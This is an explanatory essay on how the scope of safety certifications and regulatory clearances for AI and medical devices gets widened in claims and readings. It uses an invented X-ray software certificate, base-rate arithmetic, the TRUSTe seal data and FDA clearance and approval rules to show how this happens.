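# Scope creep in safety certification claims for AI systems

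## What a certificate says: object, requirements and scope

Safety certification means checking a product, process or organisation against stated requirements and then issuing a formal statement that it meets them. Makers of electrical goods, medical devices and machinery have long sold their products under such statements. AI developers now cite them too, and some laws require them. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) explains that this is the process of demonstrating that a system complies with the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

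A certificate applies to one version of one product, assessed for one kind of use against one list of requirements at one time. Scope creep occurs when people come to state or read it as a general assurance of safety. A marketing department may shorten the statement until its limits are lost, or a buyer may never have known that it had limits. To tell whether a claim has grown, readers need to know its original scope, which the certification trade describes in a fairly exact vocabulary.

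### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define the basic terms in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, detailed or general, usually found in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. The definition doesn't mention safety, so a successful assessment is evidence about safety only if the requirements deal with safety, and it is good evidence only if the requirements are good.

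The object is the thing being assessed, which may be a product, a service, a design, a set of data, a person or a whole organisation. Assessors first select what to examine, for example by drawing samples, and then establish facts through testing, inspection or audit. Next comes a review of whether that work was suitable and adequate, followed by a decision on whether it has shown that the object meets the requirements. If it has, a formal statement to that effect is issued, a step called attestation. ISO/IEC caution that this assurance is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

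The name of an attestation depends on who issues it. An attestation by the organisation that provides the object is a declaration, often called a self-declaration. The work of a consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control counts as the company's own. Certification is attestation by a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. "Self-certification", a phrase companies often use, is therefore a contradiction in terms. A second party, such as a buyer or a regulator that enforces consumer-protection law, has a user's interest in the object. ISO/IEC have no special term for a second party's attestation, and a regulator's decisions, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance of a medical device, have their own legal names.

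Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular assessment activities. It applies only to the assessor, so a product tested by an accredited laboratory is not itself accredited. ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory, and that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO itself writes standards but does not certify or accredit anyone, so no company can truthfully claim to be "certified by ISO".

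ISO/IEC 17000 defines the scope of attestation as the "range or characteristics of objects of conformity assessment covered by attestation". For products, ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), is more concrete. The scope of a certification identifies the product, the certification scheme (the rules and procedures under which the certification body assessed it) and the standards the product met, with their dates of publication. The date matters because committees revise standards, and a certificate against an old edition does not cover anything that a newer edition added.

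### Test result, certificate, mark and advertisement

People use the word "certified" to mean several things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A company makes software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Version 2.1 flags suspected cases in adults, and a radiologist also reads every image. An independent laboratory runs the software on 2,000 archived X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung. The software flags 900 of the 1,000 images with the condition and leaves 900 of the other 1,000 unflagged. Its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and its specificity (the share of images without the condition it leaves unflagged) are therefore both 90%.

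Those figures are the test result for those 2,000 images. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, says in *42.1 Question on Reporting* that every test report under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories, must state that the results relate only to the items tested. A laboratory may not omit this statement even if the customer agrees in writing. BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, notes that the customer alone decides what the laboratory tests and how, whereas a certificate does not leave that choice to the customer. An honest laboratory can therefore issue a flattering report if the customer chooses a favorable test.

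A certificate adds requirements and a judgement to the laboratory's report. Suppose a scheme requires sensitivity and specificity of at least 85% each on adult chest X-rays. A certification body reviews the report, decides that version 2.1 of the software meets the requirement, and issues the company a certificate. A hospital that sees only the certificate learns that the software passed, but must ask for the report to learn by how much.

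A mark is a symbol or short phrase that stands for an attestation, in this case perhaps a badge on the software's opening screen. ISO/IEC 17030, *Conformity assessment* (2021), covers third-party marks. (Other marks can rest on a maker's own declaration, as the EU's CE marking often does.) The standard requires that the public can find out who issued a mark and which aspects it covers, such as safety or environmental performance. This information can appear in an accompanying leaflet or on a public web page instead of on the mark itself, so a mark can comply with the standard even if its limits are stated where few buyers will look.

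The holder's advertising claim comes last. The company's website might offer "AI certified to detect collapsed lungs". Every word is defensible, but the claim omits the version number, the restriction to adults and the radiologist's involvement. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certification bodies to include in their contracts that the client will keep its claims consistent with the scope of certification and make no statement that the body may consider misleading. These contracts don't bind a reseller, journalist or hospital manager who repeats the claim. Marks offer somewhat more protection, because the owner of a protected symbol can take legal action against outsiders. Holders also misuse marks. ISO's brochure *Misuse of third party marks of conformity* gives examples of inappropriate use by authorised users as well as fraud. For certificates against its own quality management standard, ISO recommends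 the wording "certified to ISO 9001:2015", which at least identifies the standard and its edition.

### Five dimensions of scope

A product, a scheme and a dated standard are enough to identify a certificate, but someone deciding whether to rely on it needs more information, which falls under five headings. The table gives the invented certificate's scope under each heading.

| Dimension | What it settles | The X-ray software |
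|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Which thing the assessors examined | Version 2.1, as the company submitted it |
| Property | Which quality the requirements concern | Sensitivity and specificity for collapsed lung, at least 85% each |
| Intended use | For whom, by whom and under what conditions | Adult chest X-rays that a radiologist also reads |
| Strength of evidence | How the assessors know | One laboratory test on 2,000 archived images, with no trial in a working hospital |
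| Time | When the attestation holds | Three years from 1 March 2026, and only while version 2.1 stays unchanged |

Ordinary commerce creates pressure to extend certificates to other products and versions. *The Pressures of Similarity* (Bankov, 2026), an article for the American accreditation body A2LA, reports that laboratories increasingly receive requests to apply test results to products they never physically tested. Most often the cause is mundane, such as a growing list of model numbers or a different part number for each region. An untested kettle may differ from the tested one only in colour, but version 2.2 of a software product may behave differently on every image, and someone outside the company may have made the change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many AI applications depend on language models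 that third parties maintain and can update without notice, which undermines the assumption that the certified configuration stays frozen. Where a mark relates to only part of a product, ISO/IEC 17030 requires rules to keep people from thinking that it applies to the whole.

A certificate covers only the property it names. The X-ray certificate concerns collapsed lungs, so it is no evidence that the software can spot a broken rib or keep patient records secure. Its 90% detection rate is also an average. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test were large and 200 were small. The software could have found 95% of the large ones (760) and only 70% of the small ones (140) and still have reached 90% overall. Unless the requirements set a separate minimum for small cases, it would receive the same certificate as software that found 90% of both.

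The certified result may depend on the conditions of the intended use. Lee and colleagues describe a safety case, the structured argument engineers write to justify a system, as an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Without that context, the claim is incomplete. In the example, the radiologist who also reads each X-ray has a chance to catch the one collapsed lung in ten that the software misses. If a hospital uses the software to decide which images a radiologist need not read, nobody looks at those misses. The certificate does not cover this use, even though the software is the same and may be just as accurate. It also does not cover children, whose X-rays were not in the test.

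Two certificates can look alike but rest on very different evidence. According to ISO/IEC 17065, some schemes combine initial testing with an assessment of the supplier's quality management, followed by surveillance that includes samples from the open market. Others consist only of type testing, in which specimens of the product are tested. The amount of test data also matters. If the software finds 900 of 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 88% to 92%, which is above the scheme's minimum. If it finds 90 of 100, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval is about 83% to 94%, so the true sensitivity could be below the minimum.

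An attestation records a finding made on a certain date. Assessors keep it valid through surveillance, the systematic repetition of assessment activities, and can suspend or withdraw it. The 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000 also added "expiry" to its terms. ISO/IEC 17065 requires the holder to report without delay changes that may affect its ability to meet the requirements, such as a modification to the product. This rule works reasonably well for changes that the holder makes and knows about. It is much less effective when a hospital buys new X-ray machines whose images look unlike the archived ones, because the product has not changed.

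### One certificate, two hospitals

Even a hospital that stays within the scope on all five dimensions can misread what a flag means. Suppose two hospitals each use version 2.1 as intended on 1,000 adults. At the first, 20 patients have a collapsed lung. At the second, which treats many accident victims, 200 do. Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% at each hospital.

| | Laboratory test | First hospital | Second hospital |
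|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a collapsed lung | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 18 | 180 |
| False flags | 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | about 16% | about 69% |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 100 | 2 | 20 |

At the first hospital the software correctly flags 18 of the 20 patients who are ill. It also flags 10% of the 980 who are not, which makes 98 false flags, so only 18 of 116 flags are right. At the second hospital it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 others, and 180 of 260 flags are right. If *p* is the proportion of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

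share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A flag from this software multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by nine (90% divided by 10%), whatever the odds were beforehand. The odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49 at the first hospital and from 1:4 to 9:4 at the second.

A doctor at the first hospital who took "90% accurate" to mean that nine flags in ten are right would be wrong about most of the patients flagged. Nine flags in ten are right only in the laboratory, where half the images showed the condition. Flags are less reliable at the first hospital than at the second, but the absence of a flag is more reliable there. It is correct for 882 of 884 patients at the first hospital and 720 of 740 at the second.

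This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the ward as in the archive, which is optimistic because a busy hospital may see smaller or less obvious cases than those in a test set. The certificate is the same in both places, but the certification body could not have printed on it the share of flags that are correct, because that share depends on each hospital's patients. At most, it could have printed the share for a few stated proportions of ill patients and left each hospital to find its own proportion.

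## How a narrow approval comes to be read as a broad one

The slogan "AI certified to detect collapsed lungs" omits most of the X-ray certificate's limits, and others may shorten it further when they repeat it. A reseller might file the product under "certified chest X-ray AI", and a hospital might then promise patients "certified AI" in a leaflet. Nobody has lied, but a patient who reads the leaflet could easily believe that an assessor checked everything the software does.

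### What counts as scope creep

Scope creep is the widening of an attestation's stated or understood meaning beyond its scope. It happens when someone relies on a genuine attestation to make a claim or form a belief that goes beyond it on at least one of the five dimensions of scope. The widened claim may be true. Version 2.2 may find collapsed lungs as well as version 2.1 does, but the certificate for version 2.1 doesn't show that. A reader can also cause scope creep by reading a certificate too broadly, even if no one has written anything false.

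Scope creep and forged certification marks both mislead buyers, but they need different remedies. A company forges a mark when it copies a certification body's logo without applying for certification. A buyer can detect this by asking the body whether the certificate exists. The same check won't detect scope creep, because the certificate is real.

A standard's requirements may also be too low. If the X-ray scheme required a sensitivity of only 55%, a hospital could know exactly what the certificate covered and still have learned almost nothing useful. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines this problem in audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a particular person. It considers how a standard's design can contribute to "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. Researchers have raised a similar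 worry that an audit of an AI hiring tool under New York City's Local Law 144 might satisfy the law without fully assessing bias.

In a careless assessment, the requirements are sound but the assessors did not do the work, so the attestation is false even when people read it narrowly. Over-reliance concerns how people use a system. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) describes overtrust as users trusting a system more than it deserves and so relying on it too much. A radiologist who stops looking closely at unflagged images because the software has been right all month is over-relying on it, and might do so even if nobody had certified it. Scope creep can also cause over-reliance.

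### Who widens a claim, and how

The issuer, the holder, the reader, or an intermediary such as a journalist or reseller can widen a claim on any of the five dimensions. The table gives an invented claim for each dimension, using the certificate for version 2.1.

| Dimension | Widened claim | Who makes it | What the certificate supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and version | "Our imaging products are certified." | The company (holder) | Version 2.1 of one product |
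| Property | "Regulators' tests show the AI is safe." | A newspaper (intermediary) | Sensitivity and specificity for collapsed lung |
| Intended use | "It's certified, so it can clear normal X-rays overnight." | A procurement officer (intermediary) | Adult X-rays that a radiologist also reads |
| Strength of evidence | "Our mark means proven in hospitals." | The certification body (issuer) | One laboratory test on archived images |
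| Time | "There's a certificate on the wall, so it must be fine." | A patient in 2030 (reader) | Three years from 1 March 2026 |

In AI research, a certificate for one property can also be read as covering others. Tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, can make a classifier change its answer. "Certified robustness" methods calculate a distance around a given input within which no change can alter the answer. The certificate is a mathematical guarantee, not an approval from an outside body, but the word "certified" can mislead readers in the same way. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, and the answer may be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would receive a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one. Cullen and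 colleagues worry that people who deploy a "certifiably robust" model may see no need for other security measures.

Responsibility is less obvious when readers broaden a claim themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, holds the seller responsible in its guidance on environmental marketing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certifications and seals of approval* gives the example of EarthSmart, a fictional independent certifier of low chemical emissions. Certified products carry EarthSmart's globe icon on their labels. In the FTC's view, shoppers will probably take the icon to mean that the product has far-reaching environmental benefits and that EarthSmart certified all of them. If the seller can't substantiate those benefits, the label is deceptive, even though the certificate is real and every printed word is true. The seller can avoid the problem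 by stating that the certification covers reduced emissions during use.

The FTC noted in the Federal Register (2010) that this guidance is not itself an enforceable regulation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) is law, and it prohibits environmental claims about an entire product when they concern only one aspect of it. For example, a seller may not advertise a product as "made with recycled material" if only the packaging is. According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), the rules apply from 27 September 2026, and authorities need not show that such a claim affected anyone's decision to buy. Both the guidance and the directive concern environmental marketing, so a seller who overstates the scope of a safety certificate is subject instead to more general law on misleading advertising.

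### Why widening is to be expected

Scope creep does not require anyone to plan it. An argument for expecting it runs as follows:

1. A mark must be short, so it leaves out most of the scope.
2. Most readers cannot check what it leaves out.
3. Holders gain when readers take a mark broadly.
4. Holders often pay the issuers, who also promote their own marks, so issuers have little reason to correct a broad reading.

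Broad readings will therefore arise, and the people best placed to correct them will mostly not do so. All four premises are partly right but need qualifying, and the argument also depends on an unlisted assumption about readers.

Labels have limited room to explain what a certification covers. In another of the FTC's examples, a bottle of window cleaner carries a seal reading "Environment Approved," for which the certifier had evaluated 35 attributes. The label is too small to list them all, and the FTC accepts a pointer to a web page if the label also makes clear that the seal refers only to specific and limited benefits. But a short mark can still be specific, as in the five-word "Certified for reduced chemical emissions."

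The FTC also measured how much such words help, in a consumer study reported in the Federal Register. It showed people environmental claims on laundry baskets, kitchen flooring and wrapping paper, and asked whether each claim suggested seven attributes, such as being recyclable or non-toxic. On average, 52% of those who saw only the word "green" thought it implied an attribute that the claim hadn't mentioned. The average fell to 31% when the claim gave a reason, as in "green - made with recycled materials". Even when the claim gave only the specific fact, "made with recycled materials", 23% still inferred something extra. The FTC tested sellers' wording, not certifiers' marks, and it tested only the property dimension. A mark that also had to state a version, a use, a type of evidence and an expiry date would be much harder to keep short.

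"Cannot check" is too strong for the second premise, since a reader can often find the scope on a web page and a hospital can ask for the test report, but most people don't look. *The Organic Halo Effect* (Besson, Durand and Zerhouni, 2025) cites a European study in which only 16.8% of shoppers frequently read the nutrition information on food, even though it is printed on the packet. Fewer still will look up a certification scheme. "Cannot" is closest to true for strength of evidence, because a buyer may need both the laboratory's report and the training to judge it.

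There is decent evidence that companies gain from displaying certification marks. The best-documented case is TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, observes that a site can show a seal to a random subset of visitors to measure its effect on sales. Hundreds of firms kept renewing, at up to $7,999 a year, which suggests that they found the seal worthwhile. This doesn't prove that they profited from a broad reading of the seal, though TRUSTe's sales pitch suggests they did. The pitch quoted a customer who said the seal had "built confidence" among visitors and increased registrations, a larger effect than one would expect if visitors had learned only that the site met certain privacy rules.

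In other markets the mark may have no effect on customers. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Some were given a robo-adviser (software that invests on a customer's behalf) that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and others one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. Neither assurance changed their trust much compared with a robo-adviser they were told nothing about. A company can hardly profit from a broad reading of a mark that its customers ignore. Some holders also have reason to prefer a narrow reading, since a hospital that uses X-ray software outside its intended purpose may blame the maker when something goes wrong.

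TRUSTe also illustrates the fourth premise. The sites it certified paid its fees, and Edelman reports only two revocations in its first ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 user complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. It promoted its seal as a source of trust, but its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on it. In response to criticism, TRUSTe (2006) said that its process was rigorous, that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to make changes first. This answers the charge that TRUSTe approved everyone, but not the complaint that it did little after certifying a site.

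A certification can be reliable even when its holders pay for it. BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, also charged its members, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants in more detail, and its members were at least as trustworthy as other sites. It was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants. The FTC does not object to a reasonable fee in itself, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. Still, a fee gives the issuer a motive to be lax, and an issuer that sells marks also has a motive to let people think well of them. Public authorities that grant approvals may have neither motive.

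### Do readers fill the gap generously?

Even if all four premises hold, readers might assume that a vague mark covers very little. The argument works only if they assume that it covers more than it does. Psychologists have some evidence that people make this mistake, from studies of the halo effect, the tendency to infer good qualities in general from one good quality.

The University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss* describes an experiment by the psychologists Jonathon Schuldt and Norbert Schwarz. They showed students a nutrition label for Oreo cookies that listed 160 calories per serving. For some students, the label also said the cookies were made with organic flour and sugar. In that group, 38% thought the cookies had fewer calories than competing brands, compared with 12% of those who saw the ordinary label. Organic rules cover how farmers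 grow the ingredients and don't limit calories. The students also didn't need to guess the calories from the word "organic", because the label listed them.

An ethical claim can have a similar effect. The University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie* describes research in which people judged a fictional brand of chocolate to be significantly lower in calories when they read that it was fair trade. *Halo Effect and Source Credibility in the Evaluation of Food Products* (Lanero, Vázquez and Sahelices-Pinto, 2021) proposes that official labels work partly because buyers find the certifying body credible and so infer that the product is of higher quality, whatever the label specifically means.

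More recent work suggests the effect is less consistent. Besson and colleagues showed 198 adults in France twenty dishes, each with its calorie count, and told half of them that the dishes were organic. The label had no detectable effect on calorie ratings overall, but it lowered them for high-calorie dishes such as cheese pizza and raised them for low-calorie ones such as tomato soup. The researchers had expected people who often read nutrition information to be less susceptible, but those people showed the stronger effect. If that holds up, telling people to read labels more carefully will not be enough. None of these experiments involved a safety certificate, and the evidence on medical approvals and security labels needs to be considered separately.

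### When a mark is fair evidence of something else

Inferring other good qualities from a mark is not always a mistake. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a review of research on how people rate others, challenges the assumption that halo is always an error, since some of it reflects good qualities that do go together. Signalling theory gives a reason why a mark might be evidence of a quality that nobody tested. When one side, such as a software company, knows more than the other, it can reveal something about itself through an action that would be harder for a worse company to take. A firm that restricts staff access to its systems and fixes bugs quickly will find a security assessment easier to pass, and the same habits probably help it to protect customers' privacy.

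Suppose that half of 1,000 products protect privacy well, and that assessors give a security mark to 70% of those products and 50% of the others. Of the 600 products with the mark, 350 (about 58%) protect privacy well, compared with 50% of all the products. The mark is therefore weak evidence of good privacy, even though the assessors never examined privacy.

| | Protects privacy well | Does not | Total |
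|---|---|---|---|
| Has the security mark | 350 | 250 | 600 |
| Has no mark | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Of the 600 marked products, 350 (about 58%) protect privacy well, compared with 37.5% of the unmarked products. A buyer who knew only that half of all products protect privacy well would be right to raise that estimate to 58% on seeing the mark, but raising it to 90% would over-read the mark. The mark goes to 70% of the products that protect privacy well and 50% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by 1.4, from 1:1 to 1.4:1. An estimate of 90% means odds of 9:1, which would be justified only if a mark given to 70% of the good products went to fewer than 8% of the others.

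The buyer at 58% knows that the assessors checked security and treats passing as a modest clue about the company, which does not widen the certificate. A seller who advertises "certified, so your data stays private" does widen it, by presenting the certificate as a finding about privacy. The advertisement widens the certificate even though marked products are somewhat better on privacy than unmarked ones.

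The right adjustment depends on two rates, here 70% and 50%, which issuers seldom know and almost never publish. It can even be downward. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a mark should raise a reader's confidence in a quality only if products with that quality receive the mark more often than products without it. TRUSTe's seal failed this test when Edelman compared its members with about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman served. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address to measure how much junk mail arrived, and installed the programs each site offered on separate virtual computers to check for spyware.

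| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the TRUSTe seal. Seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's estimate of the odds that a site was trustworthy from about 39:1 to 17:1. Edelman found the same pattern after controlling for traffic and type of site, and after limiting the comparison to sites with downloads or sign-up forms. BBBOnLine's members did better than average, but with only three untrustworthy sites among them, the difference was not statistically significant.

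Edelman attributes this result to adverse selection. Sites with something to hide had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves. Careless assessment explains part of the result, and scope creep explains another part. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict bundled spyware, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Visitors who took the seal as a sign of generally good business practice assumed protections it had never included.

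One would expect visitors to learn this eventually and stop caring about the seal, at which point sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that learning is slow, and that early members with good reputations lend credibility to later ones. None of TRUSTe's 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, while 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This assumes that sites had not changed their behaviour in the meantime.)

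A mark also gives buyers no reason to prefer one product to another if the law requires every product in the category to meet the requirement it certifies. The requirement may still have kept worse products off the market. The EU's directive prohibits sellers from presenting such a requirement as a distinctive feature of their own product.

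## Cleared, approved, registered: the FDA's terms and AI devices

US law requires a decision from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company may sell many kinds of medical device, so "FDA cleared" doesn't set such a device apart from its lawful competitors. Sellers still use the phrase in advertisements, and some write "FDA approved" instead, which refers to a different decision. The FDA uses separate terms because it asks a different question for each decision.

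Which term applies to a device depends mostly on its risk. On a page for consumers, the FDA describes three classes of device. Class I devices (47% of the total), such as elastic bandages, have minimal potential for harm. Class II (43%) includes powered wheelchairs and some pregnancy tests. Class III (10%) covers pacemakers and other devices that sustain life, are implanted or could cause unreasonable harm.

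### Four ways onto the market

The lightest requirement is registration. Companies that make or distribute devices generally register their premises with the FDA every year and list their products. For most Class I devices, such as manual stethoscopes, a company needs nothing more from the FDA before it starts selling. To register, companies do not have to submit evidence that the device works. The FDA warns shoppers that an entry in its registration database does not mean a device has been approved, cleared or authorised, and that the agency does not issue registration certificates.

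Devices of moderate risk usually need clearance, also called a 510(k) after a section of the law. The company compares its product with a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), the new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the technological characteristics differ significantly, the company must show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate and does not raise different questions of safety and efficacy. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but only a small percentage of 510(k) submissions need them.

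The X-ray software in the earlier example would probably take this route. Its maker might choose as the predicate an older cleared program that also flags collapsed lungs for a radiologist, and show that version 2.1 does as well on archived images. Clearance would then mean that version 2.1 is substantially equivalent to the older program. It would not show that the older program worked well, or that patients recover more often in hospitals that use the software. The FDA's consumer page explains substantial equivalence as being "as safe and effective" as a device already on the market. Readers who overlook the comparison may wrongly conclude that the FDA found the software "safe and effective".

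The FDA's De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate because nothing like them is on sale. The company has to show that its device is safe and effective, and a successful application creates a new device category with its own product code. Later products can use the first one as their predicate and need only show equivalence to it. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 40 De Novo grants to AI devices up to June 2026. The FDA later issued 181 clearances under the product codes that 22 of them created. Those 22 grants are much weaker evidence that the later devices are safe and effective than that the original 22 are.

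Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the only one of these decisions that the FDA calls "approval". The company must submit valid scientific evidence from human clinical trials. According to the Institute of Medicine's comparison of the two main routes, approval depends on whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, while clearance depends on whether it is substantially equivalent to another device "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

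| Route | What the FDA asks | Evidence | What the outcome does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing | Nothing about how well the device works | None about the device's performance | That anyone at the FDA has examined the device |
| 510(k) clearance | Is it substantially equivalent to a device legally on sale? | A comparison with the predicate, seldom with clinical data | That the device, or its predicate, improves patients' health |
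| De Novo authorisation | Is this new type of device safe and effective? | Evidence about the device itself | That later devices of the same type met the same test |
| Premarket approval | Is it reasonably safe and effective for its intended use? | Human clinical trials | That it is safe for other uses or better than the alternatives |

The routes also differ in speed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, a study of 952 AI devices, gives median review times of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for premarket approval. Only four of the devices went through premarket approval, so the last figure is rough.

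### Chains of predicates

The system dates from 1976, when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments. The law put every new device into Class III unless it was substantially equivalent to a type that was already on the market or that the FDA had placed in a lower class. Fully reviewing every other new device would have put an enormous burden on the agency. The FDA came to accept comparisons with devices that had themselves been cleared by comparison, a practice known as piggybacking, and Congress endorsed this in 1990. If device A was on sale in 1975, the FDA can clear B as equivalent to A, C as equivalent to B, and D as equivalent to C. Nobody has to compare D with A, and the FDA may never have assessed A.

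Small losses can add up along such a chain. Suppose the first X-ray program found 90% of collapsed lungs. Each successor must be as safe and effective as its predicate, but every study has a margin of error, so a program that is two points worse may pass. After four such steps, the latest program finds only 82%, missing 18 cases in every 100 where the first missed 10.

Devices can also improve along a chain of predicates, since each may be better than its predicate and still count as equivalent. According to a congressional report on the 1990 law, the standard was expected to evolve slowly with the general level of products on the market. But companies don't have to choose the best predicate. Once cleared, a device can serve as a predicate unless the authorities ban it or take it off the market as adulterated or misbranded. The FDA estimated that 29% of the devices it had cleared had never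 gone on sale or were no longer available, and all of these could still serve as predicates. The Institute of Medicine concluded in 2011 that the FDA's records were too poor to trace the decisions behind a current clearance.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, report that a third of the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route trace back to devices without AI. The FDA has to conclude somewhere along each of those chains that software whose rules were learned from data raises no different questions of safety than a device without AI. Buyers who know only that a product is "cleared" cannot tell whether its predecessors were similar software.

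A cleared device can also come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed. Makers largely decide for themselves when a change, or a series of small changes, is significant enough to need a new 510(k), and the Institute of Medicine called the drift that may result "creep". For example, in 2005 the FDA cleared one company's test for the hormone cortisol in saliva, with a measuring range of 0.537 to 80 nanograms per millilitre. According to the FDA's *DRG Instruments GmbH* (2025), a warning letter, the company later sold a version with a different antibody and a range of 0.09 to 30. Patients who take the test often have levels above 30, so the new version could miss Cushing syndrome, a disorder of excess cortisol. The FDA had objected to the new antibody in 2017, but the changed test still had no clearance in 2025.

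Makers update AI software often, and the FDA has tried to deal with these changes in advance. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future modifications. The plan openly widens the scope of the clearance at the time of review, instead of leaving the maker to judge each update later.

### "FDA approved" as an offence

Federal rules prohibit sellers from presenting clearance as approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of substantial equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device". Even without an outright lie, a company that creates an impression of official approval based on its compliance with the 510(k) rules is misbranding its device, which violates the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Misbranding by reference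 to establishment registration or to registration number* applies the same principle to companies that have only registered.

Until 1997, the law prohibited companies from referring to FDA approval in labelling or advertising, even for devices that had it, as the FDA's *Labeling Requirements* explains. Companies with approved devices may now say so.

The FDA has seldom cited either rule in its published warning letters. In 2022 the law firm Goodwin counted four letters since 2017 that cited the clearance rule and thirteen that cited the registration rule. Many of the clearance violations were simple, such as a list of cleared devices under the heading "FDA Approvals". Twelve of the registration letters concerned masks and antibody tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. In nearly all of these cases the company's website showed an unofficial "certificate of FDA registration" from a third party,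 often with the FDA's logo and US flag imagery. Some certificates included a disclaimer that they did not denote approval, but the FDA still found them misleading because the disclaimer's wording and placement made it easy to overlook.

King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters*, another law firm's list, gives a partial update. Two of its 31 letters involve misrepresented regulatory status. One is the letter about the cortisol test, in which the FDA also objected to another of the company's products. The website called that product "Now FDA Approved" and elsewhere described it as exempt from FDA review. The FDA asked the company to clarify the statement.

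The other is the FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025). The company had registered an AI app as exercise-measuring equipment, a category that needs no clearance, but its website offered a five-minute gaze test on an iPad to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The app stores showed the FDA's logo and the words "FDA Approved", and the website said "FDA Certified". The FDA had neither approved nor certified the app. It based the charge over these claims on the general prohibition of false or misleading labelling and did not cite the registration rule, so a count like Goodwin's, of letters that cite the two special rules, would leave this case out.

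Claims about what a device can do cause trouble more often than the word "approved". Ten of the 31 letters on King & Spalding's list involve claims beyond the device's authorisation or exemption. The FDA judges a product's intended use partly from its advertising, so a company can take a lawful device outside its clearance without changing its code. Exer Labs sold an app that was exempt from clearance as exercise-measuring equipment. In *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), the FDA objected that the company's website advertised the app to screen for, diagnose and treat disorders, including Parkinson's disease. The FDA treated this as a new intended use, which made the app an unauthorised device.

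This makes US device law unusually strict about new uses. A seller who stretches a clearance to a new use makes the sale itself unlawful, whereas with an ordinary certificate the main question is whether the advertisement misleads. The problem is still common among the companies that the FDA pursues. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) covers twelve letters from April to June 2026, and in eleven of them the FDA alleged that a device lacked a required clearance or approval. Five letters concerned new intended uses, six concerned modifications that needed a new 510(k), and five concerned devices with no authorisation, with some letters in more than one group. These counts don't show how common overstated claims are in the market, because they include only companies that the FDA noticed and chose to warn.

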